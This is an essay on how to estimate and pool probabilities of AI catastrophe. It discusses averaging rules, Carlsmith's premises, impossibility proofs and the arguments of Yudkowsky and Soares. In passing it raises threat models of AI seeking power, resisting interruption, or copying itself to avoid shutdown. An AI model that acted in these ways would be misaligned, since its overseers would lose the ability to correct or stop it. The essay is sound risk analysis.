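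A forecaster's estimates for different premises about AI could easily be correlated. If researchers discovered that training reliably gives AI systems the goals their developers intend, she would lower her estimates for several of Carlsmith's premises at once.

In principle, she can allow for this by judging each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. In the two-premise example, the truth of the first premise would be strong evidence that both deserve 99.9%, so her probability for the second given the first should be 99.8% rather than 50%.

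### "Dissolving" AI risk

In 2022 the Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about AI. Its central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if somebody builds AGI (artificial general intelligence), and it said a figure such as 3% would radically change its plans. Bates's entry, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (also posted under the pen name Froolow), gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI.

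Bates, a health economist, asked 42 readers of blogs and forums interested in AI risk to estimate the probabilities of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions set no deadline and assumed that somebody builds AGI. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. This sampling method came from a calculation about alien civilisations.

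Multiplying the average answers to the six questions gave 18.7%. The geometric mean of odds for the 5,000 simulated products, an average that gives very low values more influence, was 1.6%. About half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more. Bates concluded that the risk is probably below 3%.

Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average rather than from spreading out the inputs. The 18.7% was the product of six geometric means of odds. With arithmetic means, the product was 9.7%. The arithmetic mean of the 5,000 simulations was also about 9.7%, as follows from the equation for independent inputs. The 1.6% is a different average of the same simulations.

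Readers of the essay objected that mixing different respondents' answers treats the six steps as independent. When Bates instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean rose to 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds to 2.3%. Bates thought an error of this size tolerable in an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, but the error can be larger. Averaging Kokotajlo's and Thorstad's inputs to Carlsmith's model premise by premise and then multiplying the averages gives 4.4%, while averaging their two products gives 22%.

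Another problem with the claim about low-risk worlds is that Bates recorded only one number per question. A respondent who answers 50% may think the step resembles a coin toss, or she may be torn between 1% and 99%, and the survey couldn't distinguish these views. The spread of the simulations shows how much 42 people disagree, which may be more or less than the uncertainty a well-informed person would have.

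Readers also asked which average should guide a decision. Suppose an insurer covers many unrelated disasters, half with a 20% chance of happening and half with a 0.02% chance, and can't tell them apart. About 10% of its policies will pay out. If it based its premiums on the geometric mean of odds, which is 0.7%, it would soon go bankrupt. The Future Fund had asked for probabilities at which it should be willing to bet, so the arithmetic mean was the better answer. The choice mattered because the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, was below the Fund's 3% example, while the arithmetic mean, 9.7%, was above it.

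Bates cared more about the distribution than about any average, and the essay is more convincing on this point. If most of the risk comes from a few combinations of answers, finding out whether one of them is right is very valuable. Bates suggested starting with the question of whether people could stop an AI system that had begun to gain power, because its answers best separated the high-risk simulations from the low-risk ones.

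### Three ways to pool

The choice of average matters just as much when several people have each given a single figure. Combining their figures into one is called pooling. The arithmetic mean adds the probabilities and divides by the number of people, and the median is the middle figure, or halfway between the middle two. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds (o) and takes

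pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The pooled probability is the pooled odds divided by one plus the pooled odds. Taking the geometric mean of the odds is the same as averaging the log-odds. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) calls the arithmetic mean linear pooling and the geometric mean of odds logarithmic pooling.

A single probability of 0 forces the geometric mean of odds to 0, as long as nobody says 1. The person who says 0 has odds of 0 and everyone else's odds are finite, so the product is 0, its nth root is 0, and the pooled probability is 0. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect. By the same argument, a single 1 forces the result to 1 if nobody says 0. If one person says 0 and another says 1, the product is zero times infinity, which is undefined. Some software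 returns 50% in that case, but Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that this is a convention and doesn't follow from the rule.

Twelve reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070. Nine of them also gave a number for every premise, and their totals range from Thorstad's 0.00002% to Kokotajlo's 65%. Of the other three, Wallace gave 2%, Soares gave more than 77%, and the second anonymous reviewer gave less than 0.001%. The table treats those two bounds as exact figures.

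| Figures included | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% |
| Without the lowest (Thorstad) | 18.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Without the highest (Soares) | 11.3% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Without either | 12.4% | 2.75% | 2.2% |
| All twelve, with Thorstad's changed to 0 | 16.8% | 2.75% | 0% |

With all twelve estimates included, the arithmetic mean is 13 times the geometric mean of odds. Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland account for 85% of the arithmetic mean, and the two lowest reviewers could divide their estimates by another million without visibly changing it. Removing Thorstad's estimate, however, more than doubles the geometric mean of odds. If one of the twelve people divides her odds by a million, the pooled odds fall by the twelfth root of a million, or a factor of about 3.2. That effect is modest for such a large change, but she can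 lower her odds without limit, and an estimate of zero makes the pooled odds zero.

### The case for the arithmetic mean

Tammet and colleagues ask which rule gives the correct probability under different assumptions about where the numbers come from. The arithmetic mean is correct when exactly one of several alternatives applies and each is equally likely. If a legislator believes that one of the twelve reviewers has the right probability but has no idea which one, her own probability should be the mean of their estimates, 16.8%.

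The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The arithmetic mean gives each event one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to 97.5%, and the median gives each 25%, which adds up to 75%. One can rescale the numbers to reach 100%, but then the estimate for the first event depends on whether anybody asked about the other two.

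Another argument for the arithmetic mean is that a single source can move the mean of n probabilities by at most 1/n, whereas an unreliable source can move an average of log-odds by any amount.

That protection is weaker than it sounds when the true probability is tiny. A commenter on the same post imagines asking ten people for the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 20 million, and the median is one in 100 million.

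Another commenter replied with a case where the lone dissenter is right. Ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within a year. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that it occurs in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are identical to those in the lottery example, so no pooling rule that uses only the numbers can get both cases right.

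### The case for the geometric mean of odds

The geometric mean of odds works well with Bayes' rule. Suppose one expert gives a claim 1% and another gives it 50%, and then both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 20. They can update separately and pool afterwards, or pool first and then update:

| Rule | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 56% | 87% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 67% | 67% |

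The geometric mean gives the same answer either way because multiplying everyone's odds by 20 multiplies their geometric mean by 20. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists the arithmetic mean's failure to do this as one of the standard objections to it. Another is that events every expert considers independent are usually not independent under the averaged probabilities.

Defenders of the arithmetic mean have a good reply to the first objection. The expert at 50% gave the evidence about nine times the probability her colleague did, so once it arrives she should get about nine times the weight. With weights of roughly 90% and 10%, updating before averaging also gives 87%. The arithmetic mean goes wrong only if the weights stay equal after one expert has predicted the evidence better than the other.

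A second argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it takes into account how low a low estimate is. Suppose one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%. If the second expert had instead said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 5.05% to 5%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1% to about one in 95,000. This sensitivity is an advantage if she has good reasons for the extra zeros and a drawback if she added them for emphasis.

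According to Tammet and colleagues, the geometric mean of odds is exactly right when both sources report the same evidence. When the sources have separate evidence, no average is right. Suppose two experts start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each move to 25%. Each has found 3-to-1 evidence against the claim, so their combined evidence is 9 to 1 against it, and the pooled probability should be 10%, lower than either expert's figure.

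Carlsmith's reviewers don't fit neatly into any of these cases. They all read the same report, which suggests they shared evidence, but they also brought their own views of how technology develops, and at most one of those views can be entirely right.

The choice of pooling rule also corresponds to the choice of scoring rule. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* gives the example of a meteorologist whose three hurricane models give 10%, 25% and 70%. Compared with picking one model at random, reporting the arithmetic mean of 35% improves her Brier score by 0.065 on average, whether or not the hurricane comes. Reporting the geometric mean of odds, 31%, improves her log score by 0.17 on average, again in either case. So people who think the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters enough to use the log score have a reason to pool odds, while people content with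 the Brier score have a reason to average probabilities.

### What resolved questions show

In practice, the geometric mean of experts' odds is usually more accurate than the average of their probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues, who compared pooling rules on forecasts of geopolitical events. On 847 resolved Metaculus questions, with more weight on recent forecasts, the geometric mean of odds had the best Brier score, at 0.116, followed by the median at 0.121 and the arithmetic mean of probabilities at 0.122. The ranking by log score was the same.

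The median also tends to beat the arithmetic mean. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports this from a forecasting tournament, using the first thirty forecasts on each question, and attributes it to the median's resistance to outliers. But the advantage can disappear when the forecasts are similar. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) pooled ten runs of a language-model system on each of 1,610 questions and reports a score of 0.1138 with the median, 0.1140 with the arithmetic mean, and 0.1142 after dropping the highest and lowest runs.

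None of this tests the rules on disagreements like the one among Carlsmith's reviewers. The Metaculus forecasts all lay between 1% and 99%, where the three rules seldom differ much. A rule that does best on those forecasts might do badly when one person says 77% and another says one in five million, and nobody has enough resolved questions of that kind to check.

The median has its own weakness when a group splits into two camps. If six people say 0.1% and six say 50%, the median is 25%, which nobody believes. Adding one more person to either camp moves the median to that camp's estimate, 0.1% or 50%.

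### Trimming, clipping and weighting

Trimming removes the most extreme figures before pooling. In response to a reader, Bates dropped the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each question, which raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. The headline figure therefore depended heavily on a few very low answers.

Trimming treats an estimate as a mistake because it is far from the others, whatever the reasons behind it. The two lowest estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report show why this is risky. The second anonymous reviewer may have misread a premise, which is a good reason to exclude that estimate. Excluding it raises the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 2.4%. Thorstad understood the questions and argued for his answers, so the only reason to exclude his estimate is that it differs from everyone else's. Excluding it as well raises the mean to 7.4%.

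Clipping replaces any figure below a chosen floor with the floor itself, and usually does the same near 100%. This prevents vetoes, but the floor can largely determine the answer:

| Floor for each reviewer's figure | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3% |
| One in a million | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 6.1% |

Bates changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, reasoning that nobody who gave them meant complete certainty. That is probably true, but Bates left other answers unchanged, so a respondent who wrote 0.1% counted as more confident than one who wrote 0%.

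Some forecasting systems clip the pooled probability instead. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) keeps it between 5% and 95% so that the log score stays finite. This does little harm for questions such as whether a politician will announce her candidacy by May. For a catastrophe, it would turn both 1.3% and one in a billion into 5%.

Forecasters sometimes also multiply the average log-odds by a number above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%. This step, called extremizing, has improved scores in some tournaments. The usual justification is that each person has evidence the others lack, so the group should be more confident than its average member. A factor of 1.5 would lower the reviewers' pooled figure from 1.3% to 0.15%, which is hard to justify because they had all just read the same report.

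On the Metaculus questions, giving recent forecasts more weight improved the Brier score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.130 to 0.116, more than any switch between the three rules did. Weights based on past accuracy can also help. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, learned weights for pairs of language models from the models' earlier forecasts. In 11 of 16 groups of models, the method selected a weighted pair that matched or beat the group's best single model, even though both models in the pair were individually weaker.

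Peng and colleagues had more than 1,000 shared questions in every group. Carlsmith's reviewers have no comparable record on existential risk, and in the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-run risks. Anyone who weights the reviewers must therefore base the weights on a judgement of their expertise or arguments. Readers can't see that judgement in a single pooled figure unless the weights are published too.

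Giving a reviewer a small weight also doesn't solve the problem of a zero estimate. A weighted geometric mean raises each person's odds to the power of her weight, and zero to any positive power is still zero. A reviewer who answers zero therefore makes the combined odds zero, even if she has only a thousandth of the total weight.

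## When certainty about a premise on AI is defensible

A reviewer who assigns a probability of zero can force a pooled estimate to zero even with a thousandth of the weight, so the other reviewers are entitled to ask for her reasons. They can ask the same of a modeller who assigns a premise a probability of 1, because that removes the premise from the calculation. Six kinds of support can justify a credence very close to 0 or 1.

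| Ground | How extreme a credence it can support | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Logical or definitional truth | Exactly 0 or 1 | The definition doesn't fit the thing people are worried about |
| Proof from stated assumptions | As extreme as the assumptions are certain | The real case doesn't meet one of the assumptions |
| Physical limit | As extreme as the physical theory is certain | The outcome doesn't require anyone to reach the limit |
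| Long, relevant record | About one in n after n quiet trials | Future cases differ from past ones |
| Short time window | Smaller as the window gets shorter | Somebody reuses the number for a longer period |
| Declared scope of a model | Exactly 0 or 1, inside the model | Somebody quotes the result without the condition |

A definition can make a claim certain, but this leaves doubt about whether anything fits the definition. For example, if "superintelligence" means a system that beats humanity at everything, including war, then a superintelligence would certainly win a war against humanity. Whether anybody can build such a system is still an open question.

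Physical limits are very reliable but often irrelevant. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, and no AI system will send one faster. But a signal at that speed could circle the Earth in about 0.13 seconds, so the limit hardly restricts what an AI system could do on Earth. Physics doesn't rule out human-level intelligence either, since the human brain achieves it on about 20 watts.

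A track record is good evidence about a new case only to the extent that the new case resembles the earlier ones. Millions of harmless conversations with a chatbot are excellent evidence that the next conversation with it will be harmless, but much weaker evidence that an AI system would be harmless if it ran a company unsupervised.

Even people who expect trouble from AI can be nearly certain that it won't come within a short enough period. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that a company will build superintelligence in the coming year should put the chance for the next hour at about one in 40,000, if the risk is evenly spread. Near-certainty is also defensible when a necessary step would take longer than the period in question, such as building a chip factory, which takes years.

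A modeller can treat a premise as certain if she declares it as a limit on what she is studying. To isolate the risk from AI, for example, she may assume that no nuclear war happens before 2070. She needs no evidence for this assumption, provided that everyone who quotes her answer repeats it.

The table omits expert consensus and repeated failure to find a counterexample because they seldom justify a probability like 99.9% on their own. They can justify 90% or 95%, which is usually enough to act on.

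### A theorem about learning to be human

The best-known attempt to prove that human-level AI is out of reach is the Ingenia Theorem of van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. The engineer can collect perfect examples of what people do in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The aim is a program A, no longer than some fixed size, that satisfies

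Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation that takes n bits to describe, B is the set of possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The margin ε(n) can be small, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some power of 1/n. The program only has to do slightly better than guessing, and the engineer only has to find it with non-negligible probability.

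The proof links this task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 to be intractable, meaning that the time needed to solve it grows impossibly fast with its size. In this problem, a computer receives examples with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with an efficient method for Dr Ingenia's task could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, the labels would be predictable. An efficient way to learn human behaviour would therefore also solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

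Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies the gap. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any process that a computer can sample efficiently, including a cryptographic code designed to look random. Human behaviour is one particular process with a great deal of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes people look at contain objects with edges and parts. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on cryptographic codes, and so be no help with Perfect-vs-Chance.

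If the proof worked, it would still work if we replaced "behaving like a human" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs. But neural networks learned to recognise those pictures in 2012. A similar substitution would prove that no computer can feasibly learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

The theorem shows that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce. To apply it to AI, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and prove that no learning method with helpful built-in preferences can learn it. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour hard to learn, not that it is easy.

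Van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that today's systems already seem human-like. They answer that the likeness disappears under rigorous testing, and that the errors grow out of control as situations become more complex. That may be true, but it is a prediction that experiments could confirm or refute. A system also doesn't have to resemble a human mind to be dangerous. For example, a program could be a threat because it breaks into power stations better than any person can.

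### Unpredictable systems and missing guarantees

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue for impossibility on different grounds. They hold that people and their surroundings are complex systems, that mathematics can't adequately model such systems, and that computers can only run mathematical models. The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once.

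A gamble from the physicist Ole Peters illustrates a failure of ergodicity. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, so the average across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply the money by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If every player starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while the typical player has 52p.

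Machine learning normally assumes that a system will face the same kinds of cases after training as it did during training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing new kinds of cases, so good results in training can't guarantee good results later. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the system will fail. People have no such guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds suitably to new kinds of situations without preparation, and this ability is what they mean by intelligence. They are also materialists, so they accept that a physical object can have it.

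The remaining claim is that nobody could ever obtain the right model. Its proponents point out that simulating a brain exactly would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. But an engineer who wants a capable machine doesn't need a copy of anyone's brain. Evolution produced brains without any equations for them, which shows that a capable system can arise without a complete mathematical model of one, though not that engineers will succeed in building one.

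Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticise attempts to prove that human-level AI is possible. One such attempt relies on the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range. They reply that such a network may exist without any training method ever finding it. Another relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate every finite physical system. They object that this principle is a conjecture. Both replies undermine a credence of 1 in human-level AI, but they don't support a credence of 0.

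Landgrebe and Smith also concede that faulty benchmarks don't prove their thesis. OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. It also found signs that some solutions had appeared in models' training data. Some of the flaws made models look worse, because the tests rejected correct answers.

### Proofs about trust and alignment

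*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) contains a sounder theorem that is easy to misuse. It proves that an accurate AI system that people trust can't be a human-level reasoner. An accurate system never makes a false claim, and a human-level reasoner can always solve a problem if a human has a provably correct solution. The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's method for constructing statements that a formal system can't prove. For any accurate system that people trust, it constructs a problem that a person can solve but the system can't.

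Under these definitions, a system that cured every disease but failed one specially constructed puzzle would not be human-level. The theorem gives certainty about the defined terms, but not about whether AI systems will outperform people at science or war.

Proofs that AI can't be made safe have the same weakness. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) presents "a proof of logical impossibility" for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It argues that safe systems are too hard to find, check, learn and store. Even if all its theorems are correct, a result about the hardest possible cases wouldn't show that the systems companies build are among them. Anyone who accepts Guerzhoy's objection to the Ingenia Theorem should raise it here too.

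The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) shows how often impossibility results depend on their wording. Its table lists the claim that people can't reliably interrupt an AI system as proved only under limited assumptions. Another claim in the table, that AI decisions are unexplainable, depends on treating an explanation as a proof.

### Two standard assumptions that turned out false

The Ingenia Theorem also relies on the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms. Without that conjecture, the theorem, like other results of its kind, does not show that a task is intractable. Nearly all computer scientists believe the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, researchers learned that two other widely used conjectures about hard problems were false.

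The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take time proportional to n³. For decades, researchers could speed up these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. They therefore hypothesized that nobody could lower either exponent, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard.

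*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended it.

The evidence for the hypotheses had been of three kinds:

- Experts had tried and failed for decades. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves attempted something similar with other algebraic identities, without success.
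- Researchers had proved that certain restricted kinds of algorithm could do no better. Those proofs are still correct, but the new algorithm isn't of a restricted kind. It turns the problems into counting triangles in a network and uses fast matrix multiplication.
- Many related problems seemed just as hard. But researchers had linked the problems so closely that a fast method for one gave fast methods for others, so their apparent hardness was largely the same evidence counted again.

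Researchers considered a version of the triangle problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. When a lopsided form turned out to be easier than expected, the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses proved false, along with several others.

In practice, the improvement is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% smaller than n². Even if the two methods were otherwise equally fast, the new one would take half as long only once the list reached about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, and the new algorithm also has enormous overhead. So someone who had been 99.9% sure of the exact hypothesis was wrong, but someone who had been 99.9% sure that no program would soon solve 3SUM much faster on a real computer could keep her credence.

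The 3SUM result gives little reason to doubt that NP-hard problems are intractable. Alman and Vassilevska Williams did not refute the corresponding hypothesis about CNF-SAT, a basic NP-hard problem, and they list several ways CNF-SAT differs from 3SUM. Reducing an exponent by 0.0008 is also a far smaller advance than solving an NP-hard problem efficiently. But the intractability of NP-hard problems is still a conjecture, though a widely shared one, and a proof that depends on it can't justify more confidence than the conjecture deserves.

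Claude's discovery is also relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's essay, which appeared four days later. They predict that careful testing will show machines unable to cope with sequences missing from their training data. The new algorithm was not in any training data, because nobody had found it before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a battlefield. That reply would preserve their thesis about open environments, but they would have to admit that machines can do original work in mathematics.

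### Whether an advanced system will seek power

Some people put the chance that advanced AI systems will seek power close to zero because AI is only a tool. This is harmless as a definition, but it may not describe what companies build. It fits a calculator, but may not fit an agent that plans for weeks and spends money to complete an assignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects superintelligent systems to pursue goals because systems that do so are economically useful.

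Others rely on weaknesses in the arguments for power-seeking, such as those Thorstad identified in his replies to Carlsmith and others. But rebutting an argument only returns a person to what she believed before she heard it. If she started by giving power-seeking a 10% chance, then to reach 0.1% she needs evidence that advanced systems won't seek power, such as a long record of equally capable agents that could have taken power and didn't.

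The claim that *no* advanced system will seek power is also stronger than it sounds. If companies deploy 1,000 systems and each has an independent chance of seeking power, that chance must be about one in a million to justify 99.9% confidence that none will. But the chances aren't independent if the systems share a training method, because a good method might make all of them safe and a hidden flaw might affect them all.

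Near-certainty is easier to defend for a narrow system. A chess program whose only output is a legal move can't open a bank account, whatever it computes. Its limits follow from how engineers connected it to the world, and a reviewer can inspect those connections. The argument is weaker if the program can write and run its own code.

The project in which 22 people argued over AI risk for eight weeks shows what might change minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that an AI system could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said they would respond to demonstrations. Even so, the institute expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap between the two sides, which was more than 20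 percentage points, by only about one point.

### Whether any superintelligence would kill everyone

At the other end of the scale is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", as Lawfare's review quotes them. The core of the case has four steps:

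1. A superintelligence will pursue goals, because developers want systems that get things done.
2. Its goals will differ from the ones its developers intended, because training rewards behaviour and doesn't let anyone choose what the system ends up wanting.
3. Pursuing those goals will lead it to take resources that people need to live, or to remove people as an obstacle.
4. Humanity will lose the conflict, because the system is far more capable.

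The fourth step is close to certain by definition. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book's definition of intelligence already contains its conclusion. The objection is fair in that the argument relies heavily on the definition, but a definition of intelligence can't determine what goals a system will have, so the second and third steps need separate support.

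Yudkowsky and Soares treat loss of control as an easy call, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Some outcomes are easier to predict than the path to them. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster will lose, though nobody can say on which move. We can be sure of this because beginners have lost to grandmasters thousands of times, but we have no comparable record for superintelligence.

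The worried group in the institute's project cited the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached new continents, which is the closest thing to a track record. This is evidence that the arrival of a more intelligent species can be deadly for others, but it comes from a single intelligent species, and some large mammals survived. It makes extinction a serious possibility but not nearly certain.

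Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book lacks evidence for the claim in its title. They have an interest in saying so, since critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. But their objection is sound when applied to near-certainty. If each of the four steps warrants 98% confidence given the earlier ones, the conclusion warrants about 92%. For the conclusion to reach 99%, the steps must average about 99.75%. None of the first three is a logical truth, a theorem or a physical law, and there is no record of superintelligent systems to consult.

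Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that their argument doesn't depend on one chain of premises, because survival itself requires many things to go right. That was Soares's objection to Carlsmith's model. The argument can produce very high probabilities of doom if the ways to survive are each unlikely and independent of one another, but they may not be independent. A reliable method for choosing an AI system's goals would remove much of the danger at once, so a 5% chance of finding one in time would keep the probability of doom well below 99.9%.

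Defenders of the book add that its claim is about the world, not about how confident readers should be. People say "the bridge will collapse" without meaning they are 100% certain. MIRI's figure is lower than the title suggests: its research leadership puts extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively and soon. This could mean 91%, which needs much less support than 99.9%. A modeller who assigns the premise a probability of 1 because of the book's title would be adding certainty that MIRI hasn't expressed.

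The claim is explicitly, and sensibly, restricted to current techniques, so it covers fewer systems as methods change. Anyone who multiplies its probability by the chance that *any* superintelligence arrives ignores this restriction.

A near-certain forecast of safety needs the same kinds of support. In the institute's project, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 ended at 0.12%. They still expected AI to become powerful, giving a 90% chance that it would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, compared with the worried group's 88%. But their median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, against 2045 for the worried group. Their low estimate thus depends heavily on the 2100 deadline and on the world's record of usually changing slowly. Both supports weaken if AI speeds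 up change. Many of the sceptics considered their own forecasts worryingly high.

### Whether capable systems will arrive soon

The same belief about AI can give a probability near 0 or near 1, depending on how "soon" or "capable" is defined. More than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined probability of 96% to human-machine intelligence parity before 2040. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agree with the 96% on that definition but think it is little evidence of whether AI will be able to replace workers. A modeller who uses the 96% for a premise about systems that can run an economy is applying it to a different claim.

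Physics supports the claim that machine minds could match biological ones, but it doesn't indicate when they might. According to Lawfare's review, Yudkowsky and Soares note that no physical law keeps machine minds inferior to biological ones, and compare AI to aeroplanes and rockets, which also once seemed unattainable. Leonardo da Vinci could have made the same argument about flying machines some four centuries before aeroplanes flew. MIRI's *The Problem* is more cautious about timing. It describes being "uncomfortable ruling out" highly capable AI in the near future, which is compatible with assigning it a probability of 10%.

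A near-zero probability is no easier to defend over several years. The estimate of under 1% for transformative AGI by 2043 was a product of ten uncertain judgements, none of which rested on a proof or a physical limit. AI's progress in mathematics has also surprised forecasters within a single year. Over a week or a month, someone can reasonably be almost certain that AI won't transform the economy, because factories, contracts and laws take longer to change. They should be less certain that no laboratory will train a far more capable system in that time, since a laboratory may already have an unreleased one.

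### The case for giving no number

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of the probability of extinction by AI, at least as a guide to government policy. They argue that there are three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all of them fail in this case. The first is to count past cases, but none are similar enough. The second is to deduce the probability from a theory, but nobody has a theory of how technology and government will develop. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

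The risk from large asteroids is easier to estimate than the risk from AI. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can estimate how often very large asteroids hit the Earth. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Nobody has recorded such an event, but the estimate is good because the same physics governs small and large impacts. No comparable rule connects a chatbot's small mistakes to the loss of control over a superintelligence.

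Judgements about AI vary widely, as one would expect without such a rule. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by AI ranged from 0.25% to 12%. At least a quarter of the superforecasters gave estimates too low to distinguish from zero on a graph.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that we can't use a good track record to decide whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never reports less than 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better under the log score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so that luck affects them separately. If they answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either score. That is still far more questions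 than anyone will ever ask about rare disasters, so the conclusion holds.

They suspect that most errors overstate the danger. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. An unsure forecaster may also report the high end of her range, because the log score severely punishes a missed disaster. They say less about pressures to understate the danger, because they think those who want to restrict other people's freedom carry the burden of proof.

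This is a serious argument against treating 10% or 0.1% as a measurement, and an even stronger one against 0% and 99.9%, which would require far more knowledge to justify. Having no reliable estimate of a risk is very different from having a reliable estimate near zero, although people easily move from "nobody can know" to "there is nothing to worry about".

Narayanan and Kapoor use numbers themselves. When Lina Khan called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, they said this was about a thousand times higher than what they would call optimistic. That implies a threshold of around 0.015%, 25 times lower than the superforecasters' median. They also advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, advice that makes sense only at some levels of risk.

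Suppose a restriction would do as much harm as 10 million deaths but would halve the chance, p, of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people. It would save an expected p × 4 billion lives, so it is worth having when p is above 0.25%. A government that believes these figures and refuses the restriction is acting as if p were lower. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions would increase the risk, in which case governments should refuse them at any value of p. But as a reader of their essay pointed out, nobody has measured the effect of a policy on an unprecedented risk either.

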